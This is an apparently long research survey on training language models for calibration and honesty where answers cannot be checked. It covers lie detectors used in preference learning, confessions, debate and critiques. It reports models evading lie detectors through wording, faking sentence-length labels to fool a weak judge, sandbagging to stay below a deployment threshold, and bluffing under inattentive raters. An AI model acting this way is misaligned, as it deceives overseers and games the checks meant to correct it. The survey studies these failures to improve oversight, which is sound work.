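If the Brier score is the only training reward, a model can give an answer that is certainly wrong, state 0% confidence, and receive no penalty. This seems to be roughly what happened in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), where a model trained on the Brier score alone fell from 31% accuracy to under 1%.

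*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) closes the loophole by adding one point for a right answer. If the model states confidence q and its true chance of being right is p, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The penalty (q − p)² is zero when q equals p, and p² grows with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that likelihood as its confidence.

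The same reward also follows from Kalai and colleagues' rule. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first trained a model directly on this rule, with a random confidence threshold t in each prompt. But t had little effect on the model's behavior, and the model declined to answer too often even when errors carried no penalty. Averaging a rescaled version of the rule over all values of t gives the Brier reward with the extra point, and training on this reward worked. Users can then apply any threshold to the model's stated confidence.

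### What happens without an answer key

All of these rewards depend on knowing whether the answer was right. If raters judge the answers without an answer key, the errors they miss reward bluffing, as in the earlier example. With a penalty of 3 points, a model that knows its chance of being right should answer only when that chance is at least 75%. This threshold falls to 50% if raters catch half of the errors, and to zero if they catch only a quarter.

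The Brier reward fails in a way that is harder to notice. If a claim is 30% likely to be true, and raters accept it whenever it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, they accept it 72% of the time overall. The model then earns the most reward by stating 72% confidence, so it becomes well calibrated to the raters' approval rather than the truth.

Developers can therefore apply these methods properly only to questions with known answers, and hope the result carries over to other questions. Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several texts, and tested it on six other sets. Wu and colleagues trained theirs on mathematics and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. The table gives the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

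| Study | Test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues | Six other sets | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Wu and colleagues | Hard mathematics | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Wu and colleagues | SimpleQA | 0.82 | 0.46 |

Calibration improved on unfamiliar questions, whereas ordinary right-or-wrong training on HotpotQA made it worse on them (an error of 0.46). But an error of 0.21 is still large. A model with that error could claim 80% confidence and be right 59% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill independent of factual knowledge. That seems too strong, because the model got 6% of SimpleQA right and was still far too confident.

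In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the model's ability to tell its better answers from its worse ones hardly changed, with a discrimination score of 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 elsewhere. But its stated percentages no longer corresponded to the same accuracy as on HotpotQA, which matters for deciding when to decline to answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* reports that a model with better-ranked confidence can still get a negative score on a new set of questions when its confidence was calibrated on another set. A developer can correct the percentages using labelled questions from the new domain, but only if someone is able to label them.

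*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models trained with Damani and colleagues' reward were underconfident on easy mathematics, overconfident on harder mathematics, and severely overconfident on questions from other domains. A short round of supervised training on confidence before training with the reward reduced these errors. People show a similar pattern, in which difficulty lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this pattern mainly to noise. Overconfidence on hard questions is a concern here because the questions people cannot check are often hard.

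The rest of the evidence is mixed, with discouraging results from two papers. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no stable transfer between factual recall, logic and mathematics. In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), models that learned to decline questions about time applied little of this to other subjects, and reinforcement learning made them overconfident.

By contrast, *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that its model declined questions more appropriately even outside the domains it was trained on. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that a correction fitted on easier mathematics problems helped on harder ones, but a correction fitted on harder problems generally did harm on easier ones. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), a confidence estimator trained on seven varied question sets had a lower error on an unfamiliar eighth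 set (0.12) than an estimator trained directly on that set (0.14). Varied training questions look like the most promising approach so far, but all of these tests used questions with known answers.

One reason for poor transfer may be that confidence partly reflects how hard a question looks rather than what the model knows. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) compared saved versions of the same model from different points in its training. They selected questions that one version got right and another got wrong, so difficulty couldn't explain the difference. On a full set of quiz questions, a method based on how consistently the model answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as an estimator trained on the versions under test (0.886 and 0.890). On the selected questions, the consistency method scored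 0.760 and the estimator 0.825.

Stated confidence reflects more than a question's difficulty, though. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) held difficulty constant across nine test sets and four models, and stated confidence still separated right from wrong answers with a discrimination of 0.74.

### How often leading models decline

Leading models now differ more in how readily they guess than in how much they know. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and refusals don't count either way. In November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. The current version, launched in October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score on it, 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy but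 scores 46. The published figures imply roughly these results per 100 questions.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 5 | 22 |
| Declined or partly right | 37 | 10 |
| Score if an error costs 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score if an error costs 3 | 45 | 2 |

Which model is better depends on how much harm a mistake would do. People who will act on the answers without checking them should prefer Carbon, though those who check every answer anyway may prefer Fable 5.1.

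Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate. It covers only the questions a model didn't get right, and is the share of those that the model answered wrongly instead of declining or answering in part. The rate is 11% for Carbon and about 69% for Fable 5.1, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4%. A low rate doesn't mean that a model gets many questions right. On an earlier version of the test, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

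Developers' own figures use other tests and aren't comparable. Fortune (2026) reported that the hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's launch post changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed from 12.2% to 9.4%.

### Errors the model is sure of

A model can only report doubt that leaves some trace in it. If it gives a different date each time somebody asks for the same person's birthday, a developer can use the disagreement as a sign of doubt without needing an answer key. In principle, developers could collect questions that people can't check and on which the model's answers disagree, then train it to answer them with "I don't know".

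This would not help with errors that the model repeats. In the experiment where GPT-5 answered every question twice, its two answers agreed on 56% of the questions, and a quarter of those consistent answers were wrong. The questions were difficult, so that share would be lower in everyday use.

Some of these errors come from false statements in the training data, and then the model has nothing better to offer. In other cases it does. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that models sometimes give a wrong answer with high certainty even though they can produce the right one, and that existing remedies did little about it. *HACK* (2025) therefore sorts hallucinations by two separate questions: whether the model has the knowledge, and how certain it is. (A model that states something it believes to be false is a different matter, since it has no doubt to report.)

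Calibration training can lower a model's confidence on a whole class of questions where it is often confident but wrong, if training includes examples of that class with correct labels. It can't identify the individual errors. Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong in five of every hundred answers it gives with 95% confidence. When a popular misconception concerns a question that people can't check, there may be no sign of the error, because the model learned the misconception from people's writing and repeats it every time, and raters who share it will approve.

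## Can training reward a model for saying what it believes?

Developers may be able to check whether a model believes its answer even when nobody can check whether the answer is true. They could then reward honesty directly, and a rater's ignorance of the subject would matter less. It is hard, however, to find out what the model believes without relying on the answer in question. Researchers have tried asking the model again when it has no incentive to lie, examining its internal activity, and training it to report on itself.

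### Asking the same question twice

MASK, the honesty test by Ren and colleagues, compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. Each item concerns a fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt gives the model a task where a false answer would be useful, such as drafting a press statement. The researchers also ask about the fact neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the fact has a yes-or-no answer. If the neutral answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. Otherwise, an AI judge works out what each answer commits the model to, and a program compares the results.

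| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Is the belief accurate? | Is it a lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% | Yes | No |
| 11.4% | 4% | Yes | Yes |
| 4% | 4% | No | No |
| 4% | 11.4% | No | Yes |

A model that is sincerely wrong gives the same answer in both situations, so its error doesn't count as a lie. The true figure affects only the accuracy column, so the honesty score could in principle be calculated for questions nobody can answer.

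Across 27 models available in early 2025, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a correlation of 0.87) but lied more under pressure (a correlation of −0.60 with honesty). The published lie rates ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. All of these models are now old. The honesty score also ignores omissions, and a model that dodged every question would be counted as never lying. The automatic scoring agreed with the researchers' own labels on 86% of a sample of 150.

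This comparison would have a loophole as a training reward. A model could make its two answers match by telling the truth under pressure, but it could also give the false answer in both settings. An evaluation simulator would pass too, because it gives its raters' opinion in both settings.

### Sending suspicious answers to a reviewer

A model's internal activity might reveal a lie that its answers don't. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests what happens when developers use such a signal in training. Its dataset has 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, an entertainment app's assistant has a log showing that it recommended unsuitable content to underage users. When the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, one answer admits the incident and the other denies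 it.

Careful, expensive reviewers label a small share of the examples, normally 5%. These labels train a lie detector, a simple classifier that reads the numbers a network computes partway through processing an answer. Cheap raters then judge the remaining examples, but a careful reviewer takes over whenever the detector flags an answer. In the experiment a formula stood in for both kinds of rater. A truthful answer was worth 1, a lie that the detector caught −1, and a lie that it missed 2. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the simulated raters prefer an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time and a detected one 12% of the time. (The paper gives 5% for the second figure, which doesn't follow from its rewards.)

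An undetected lie still gets the highest reward. But if the detector catches a share d of lies, the average reward for a lie is 2 − 3d, which exceeds the reward for the truth only when d is below a third. A detector that catches half of all lies should therefore be enough to make the truth more rewarding on average.

It was far from good enough for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's own answers to the same prompt. When the detector caught fewer than about 70–75% of lies, more than 85% of the trained model's answers were deceptive. With a detector that caught 57% of lies, 93% of the model's answers in one sample were lies, compared with 8% with a detector that caught 95%. The earlier calculation assumes that the model lies without regard to which lies go undetected. GRPO lets the model try different lies and reinforces those that score well, so the detection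 rate on the original examples is a poor guide to the lies the model ends up telling.

Direct preference optimisation also helped keep the model honest. With realistic detectors, it led to deception in under 25% of answers. It learned from the prewritten pairs, so the model had no chance to experiment with lies of its own. But methods that let a model try its own answers generally produce better models, so developers would give up some quality for this protection.

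Deception also depended on the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty pushed deception towards zero, while a weak one left about 90% of answers as undetected lies. At the weakest setting, every answer followed the same odd template, which opened by saying that the assistant was responding with caution. The penalty worked because the starting model was mostly honest, and it would be just as effective at keeping a dishonest starting model dishonest.

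These models evaded the detector through their wording. The detector ran on the original model's activations, so the trained model could not evade it by changing its own. Many of their lies scored just below the detector's threshold but well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught these lies but also flagged more honest answers. Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of lies and a separate monitor that is not used in training.

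### Larger models and unfamiliar data

Model size could have affected this in either direction. Larger models' internal activity separates lies from truths more clearly, which helps the detector, but a more capable reward model could also learn more precisely which lies the cheap raters fall for. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) ran the method on Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and on Qwen models up to 32 billion. When the detector caught 99% of the lies in the training data, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The trend held in both families when the detector caught at least 80% of lies, and was noisier below that.

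The trend is encouraging, but 14% is a lot. If the largest model had told the same kinds of lies as those in the training examples, at most about 1% of its answers could have been undetected lies. Training still led the model to lies that the detector missed.

A version of the method that rejected every flagged answer without sending it to a reviewer did almost as well. This works only if the detector rarely flags honest answers. When set to catch 90% of lies, a detector trained on the same kind of data as the model flagged 0.3% of truthful answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.9% from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

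Detectors trained on other data, including MASK, did not let more lies through, but they flagged many more of the honest answers, 3.7–14% for Llama and 43–67% for Qwen. For every 100,000 truthful answers from Llama, reviewers would have to read up to 14,000 instead of 300. For Qwen, they would have to read about half of all answers, so the detector would save them little work.

The detector also did badly when it had learned from other AI models' text and the developer then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on that model's own answers. At its most sensitive settings, the detector flagged more than half of the truthful answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues advise training the detector on the same kind of data as the model. This advice is hard to follow for claims that nobody can check, because somebody would have to say which of the model's answers were lies. The developer would have to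 train the detector on lies about checkable claims and then use it on uncheckable ones, which is the same kind of mismatch that caused the false flags.

The test data were also artificial. Every lie contradicted something in the conversation, so an AI model could have spotted it from the text alone. The experiments show how a lie detector of a given quality affects training, but they don't show that an equally good detector exists for lies that can't be detected from the text.

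### When is a false statement a lie?

To train or test a deception detector, researchers need examples that are definitely lies. In the Google DeepMind paper *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't have enough such examples.

Some deception may be reflex. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play, has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. Similarly, researchers once trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may just have picked up a habit. The applicants suffer either way, but a detector for hidden beliefs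 can catch the deception only if the model has a hidden belief.

Role-play is another difficulty, because a model that treats a prompt as fiction isn't lying when its character says something false. One MASK prompt casts the model as an agent who guards secret documents beneath the White House and has to tell the president whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith, Chughtai and Nanda asked the same model what job the author of such prompts probably had, it often guessed AI safety researcher.

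Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Gemini was told in its instructions that it was Qwen, a rival model, it kept to that identity under most questioning, but it dropped the act much more easily when told to *pretend* to be Qwen. If the first instruction changed its belief, "I am Qwen" is a mistake rather than a lie, but a test that compares it with Gemini's usual answer would count it as a lie.

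Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) ran into these problems on a large scale in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. In work with Anthropic, they collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings designed to bring out lies. They recorded what a model said in a neutral setting, applied pressure, and looked for contradictions. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with full information about each case, about a quarter of them changed.

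Many of the disputed cases involved sycophancy. A model that is unsure of an answer may change it at random when someone rephrases the question. If the new answer happens to match the user's opinion, a simple comparison of the two answers counts the change as a lie told to please the user. In one sycophancy setting, 46% of the labels changed on review. After the review, the researchers still found it hard to trust their best labels.

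They then trained models from Google's Gemma 3 family to detect lies. On types of lie included in the training, the chance that a detector scored a lie higher than a truthful answer rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it stayed at 0.70–0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model. Training seemed to help with new types only when they resembled the old ones on the surface. Training on cases where a model denied being able to draw with text characters helped to detect deliberately bad chess, since both involve a claim of inability, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

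EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, saw worse failures in a lie-detection contest. It tested five simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, and each scored truthful answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

### Models that provably know better

Researchers often study lying with models trained to lie. But a model trained to say the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say it without any belief about the sky. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, examined seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said.

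They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning reveals what they believe. One believes its user is female. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it uses feminine forms. When asked directly whether the user is male or female, it reasons that it knows but should deny knowing, then answers that it has no information.

Lie detection improved with general ability across 31 models of very different sizes that had only been told to lie. It mostly failed on the 13 models trained to lie. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of truthful answers cleared, for which guessing scores 0.5. The detectors that didn't read the model's reasoning fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. An AI judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but this comparison favoured it because the researchers had selected models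 whose reasoning revealed what they believed.

That selection is hard to avoid because researchers can prove that a model is lying only if they detect its real belief somewhere. The test therefore leaves out the models that hide their beliefs best.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other checks. They look even less suitable as a basis for training. A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 that is equally accurate on lies and honest answers catches 65% of lies and wrongly flags 35% of honest answers. Cundy and Gleave's models turned deceptive even when the detector caught a larger share of lies than that.

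### Asking the model whether it lied

A developer can also ask the model directly instead of using a detector. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, Anthropic's 2025 comparison of such techniques, found that simple methods did best. According to a summary, general honesty training raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 65% across five test settings. When researchers used a separate step to ask models to classify their own statements, discrimination was 0.82–0.88, even for models trained to lie.

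Capable models do well at this without special training. In the experiments by Hopkins and colleagues, the largest Qwen model scored 0.98–0.99 when asked a plain question. But models judged transcripts better when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked whether "you" had. A model can judge a transcript without insight into its own workings, so high scores may come from spotting suspicious text rather than from access to belief. Spotting suspicious text would work less well when the text doesn't reveal that a claim is false.

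A model may also lack information about why it chose an answer. In one experiment, a star beside an option suggests that it is correct. The model picks a wrong option that has a star, then justifies the choice with arguments about the subject and never mentions the star. The part of the process that writes the explanation may have no information about what drove the choice, even though the omission looks like a cover-up. In that case, labelling the explanation a lie trains the model to report something it can't find out.

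### Rewarding a separate confession

If a single reward covers both honesty and the quality of the answer, a model may sacrifice one for the other. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward them separately. After answering, the model is prompted to write a report on which instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any doubts the model has. A second reward model scores only this report, and only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps the reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

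The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be about 9% if it broke them in half of all cases, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth. Most of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

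One experiment used the same weak judge to reward a model's answers and its confessions. The task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of some other length. During training, its answers fooled the judge more and more often, but its confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

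Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a judge that can be fooled may be good enough. Suppose the judge accepts an honest confession with probability v and a false denial with probability f. Honesty earns more whenever

v > f.

A model might have a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so cheating earns more reward on average on the main task. Even if the model can also trick the confession judge half the time, confessing earns more reward than lying if the judge can confirm an honest confession more than half the time. Confirming one is usually easy, since the model can point to the line of code that defeats the test and the judge doesn't have to search the whole answer for faults.

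This argument is convincing for cheating that leaves evidence. A judge can count words, run code or look for a source that the model admits it invented. If a model confesses that it stated a medical claim it thought was false, the judge may have no evidence to check, and v could fall to the level of f. A judge that accepted every admission to avoid this problem would reward the model for confessing to lies it never told. OpenAI's method is cheap to apply widely because it doesn't need correct labels for the confessions, but it needs a judge that can recognise an honest confession.

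In a later round of training, confessions improved on most tests but seemed to get worse on one for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The model had read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the failed confessions, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't clearly say it did so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues regard these as borderline cases. Still, a developer would most need the confession to reveal the motive, since the wrong answers were already on record.

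Confessions also reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. Because the report has a fixed form, a model may answer every question honestly and still omit a problem that none of the questions cover.

### Reading beliefs from inside the model

The impossibility theorem covers only training on behaviour, not tools that look inside a model. Some of these tools look for internal features that are logically consistent in the way true statements are, while newer ones translate internal activity into ordinary text.

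*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these translators, built at Anthropic from two copies of a language model. The first copy turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity into a written description. The second tries to reconstruct the snapshot from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about the snapshot, and nobody has to label any beliefs. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool showed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

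The reward depends only on how useful the description is to the second copy, so a description can earn it and still be inaccurate as a person would read it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their audit findings by other methods. They also found that the descriptions became more informative during training.

The need for such tools is growing because the written reasoning that Cooney and colleagues' best detector relied on is becoming less revealing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors for deployed models on tools that turn internal activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable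 enough to be a primary line of defence. Using their readings as a training reward would be riskier than using them for monitoring, since training could then favour internal activity that looks honest to the tool. Many of Cundy and Gleave's models learned to get past the detector even though they could change only their wording.

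## Can critiques and debate help a weaker judge check a stronger model?

Raters may get better at judging a model's answers even if they can't see what it believes. Most proposals for this use a second AI model to point out flaws or argue the other side. These proposals depend on a single objection being easier to judge than a whole answer. For example, a tenant who won't read a 200-page lease can still check clause 41 if someone says it lets the landlord double the rent.

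One test task in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) clearly shows how a critique can make an answer easier to check. A model gets a logical formula made of many short clauses and has to set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. A judge without help has to go through all the clauses, but a critique names one that fails, which takes seconds to check. One failed clause proves the answer wrong, but if the critic finds none, the answer may still be wrong because the critic may have missed one.

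The earlier bluffing example shows how a critic could help training. In that example, a falsehood that raters catch scores −1 and "I don't know" scores 0.3. Suppose raters working alone catch 30% of false claims and never reject a true one, so that bluffing scores better than "I don't know" even when the model is certain to be wrong. Now add a critic that points out the real flaw in 60% of false claims, and suppose raters accept 80% of those objections. They then catch 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.80, or about 64%, of false claims. If the critic also invents a flaw in 30% of true claims and raters accept 40% of those objections, they reject 12% of true claims. The model now does best to say "I don't know" unless its claim is at least 55% likely to be true. But if invented flaws convinced raters as often as real ones, the threshold would be 72%, and the model would withhold many correct answers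 as well as bluffs.

### Critiques

Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained language models to summarise one aspect of a passage and to criticise such summaries. In one passage, the narrator remembers going on adventures with a quiet king, who is named in the last words as Minecraft Steve. The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the setting is a video game. Readers could easily miss this but quickly confirm it.

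Raters who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws, and most of the flaws they reported came directly from the critiques. The researchers also had people write summaries with deliberately misleading flaws. Raters with help found those flaws 50% more often than raters without it. Since the aided raters could have found at most 100% of them, the unaided raters must have missed at least a third, even though the summaries were only a paragraph long and the texts were fairly short.

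Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they were also generally better at criticising their own work. If this pattern continued, critics could keep up with the answers they criticise. However, the researchers also compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could state the flaw, and found no clear sign that the ability to state flaws was catching up with the ability to detect them. A model may therefore have information about a flaw that never reaches the rater.

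OpenAI later built CriticGPT (2024), which criticises programs. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports in its survey of earlier work that such critiques helped people find flaws in model-written code, but that critics also made up problems. Saunders and colleagues had a partial remedy for made-up problems. They forced their critic to criticise every answer, even a perfect one, and separately trained the model to estimate whether an answer had any flaw and whether a given criticism was valid. A developer can use those estimates to discard weak criticisms. But the model learned to make them from raters' judgements of critiques, so it may also rate an invented flaw as valid if that flaw usually fools raters.

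### Debate

A critic rewarded for finding flaws has a reason to exaggerate, and with critiques alone nobody rebuts it. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a way to add rebuttals. Two models give different answers to the same question and argue before a judge, who picks the winner. The term "debate" now also covers several other set-ups, as the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* points out.

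The judge needs to check only a small part of the case. Suppose an answer rests on ten claims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for six levels, with a million claims at the bottom. At each level the challenger picks the claim it considers false, and the other model has to defend it. After six rounds the judge has one small claim to check. If the answer was wrong and the challenger chose well every time, that claim is false.

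Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect players, debate lets a judge with little computing power settle any problem that a computer can solve in a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it directly would take far too long. ("Reasonable" means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.)

They also ran a small experiment, which Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. Two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit that the judge could not see. One claimed the right digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels until the judge had seen four or six. The judge, a simple image classifier, chose whichever of the two digits fitted the pixels better. Debate made the judge more accurate. However, neither program could fake a pixel, whereas a debater using language can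 make up a quotation or a statistic.

Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate on text, using questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Elasky and colleagues report that debate beat *consultancy* in this setting, where consultancy means that a single model argues for one answer. The advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too, so part of the benefit came from giving the judge evidence that developers could often show the rater directly. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried weak AI judges on mathematics, code and logic, where nothing was hidden from the judge, and found smaller gains.

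How well debate compares with consultancy also depends on who chooses the answer the consultant defends. In many experiments, researchers make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. In *open consultancy*, the model chooses which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use these models. If it is right 75% of the time, a judge who always believes it scores 75%, which is much harder to beat. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, know of no published test in which people judging a frontier model did better with an oversight method than with open consultancy.

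### Non-experts with a model, experts with the answer key

To test whether these methods help people who can't check an answer, researchers need participants who can't check it and someone else who can supply the correct answer. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tested a setup in which non-experts answer hard questions with a model's help, and experts' answers are used only for scoring. Researchers call this *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and the experts. The non-experts stand in for the people who will one day have to supervise a model that knows more than any expert.

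Bowman and colleagues tested people on questions from MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge, and QuALITY, which asks about long stories. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little to read the whole story. On both sets, people who could chat with a model did better than people alone or the model alone. The researchers suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

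Recchia and colleagues re-examined the transcripts and found a pattern that fits this explanation poorly. On the exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, while those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. Participants were most accurate when they sent no messages. Each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a right answer, and the same pattern appeared in a repeat with a stronger model. They therefore suspect that participants often simply answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

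A simple example shows how well that strategy can do. Suppose a person feels sure about 40% of four-option questions and is right on 95% of those, and the model gets 70% of all questions right. The person alone scores 53%, guessing at the rest. Together they score 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.70, or 80%, which is better than either alone, even though nobody has examined an argument. If the model gets 98% right, the team scores 97%, slightly worse than the model alone. However high its overall score, the team catches none of the model's errors on the questions the person is unsure about.

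The transcripts don't prove that this happened. People presumably ask more about harder questions, and they would get those wrong more often even if asking helped. On the story questions, Recchia and colleagues found no link between a conversation's length and its success. The strategy would have been little use there anyway, since participants hadn't read the stories, so something else must have improved their answers.

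### Sixteen hours of checking

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments using two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language.

In the first, 192 participants from the recruitment site Prolific each answered four questions while chatting with GPT-3.5. Half also saw arguments the model had written for each of the two options. The model alone got 75% of the questions right. People who only chatted with it got 69%, significantly worse than if they had copied its answers. Those who also saw both arguments got 73%, not significantly different from the model's score.

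For the second, the researchers wanted more committed people with more time, so they hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants first gave a probability for each option. They then saw GPT-4's answer with its reasons, knowing that such answers were usually but not always right, and revised their probabilities. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave their final probabilities. Half the participants also got six questions from GPT-4 meant to guide their research into that particular answer.

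GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly, or 75%. The freelancers without the guiding questions got 74% and those with them got 73%, a difference well within chance. Each freelancer had done roughly 16 hours of research, but on average they were no more accurate than someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer.

The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. But many took the absence of a contradiction as confirmation. One participant who had found nothing to dispute a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

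Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Some of the rise in confidence may have been reasonable. If 75% of answers are right, and 20 minutes of searching exposes 30% of the wrong ones and never casts doubt on a right one, then someone who finds no error should go from 75% to 81% confident in the answer. This applies even to people whose answer is wrong, because they can't tell that it is. A rise in confidence could therefore come from biased reading or from an unbiased search that was too weak to find the error. Both would do the same damage in training, since the rater would approve the false answer.

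The guiding questions were also not very good. Experts looked at the twelve questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly and judged that only 39% of its suggestions, and 55% of those it had marked as high priority, would probably lead a layperson towards the truth. So the model could do little to help people find its mistakes. In the first and larger wave of participants, the guided group did slightly worse than the others, 72% against 74%, though the second wave showed no such difference.

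Recchia and colleagues tested simple methods on old models, and they warn that their results do not settle whether debates with several rounds work. But their finding fits a wider pattern in a review they cite, by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), of 106 experiments on people working with AI. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination usually beat both. When the AI was better, as it is when people supervise a stronger model, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone.

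### When a critic helps an AI judge

Developers increasingly leave the judging to AI models, and the evidence that critics help is better when the judge is a model. Elasky and colleagues tested a version of debate in which a *proposer* writes a solution and argues for it, a *critic* chooses whether to agree, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. Their baseline was open consultancy, which has the same proposer but no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A program can check the answers to both, so the researchers could count the judge's mistakes.

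The judges were scored by macro-F1, the average of their F1 scores for wrong answers and for right answers. F1 for wrong answers is high only if the judge catches most of them and rarely marks a right one as wrong. F1 for right answers works the same way. If 70% of answers are right, a judge that approves every answer is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

| Task | Proposer and critic (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy |
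|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
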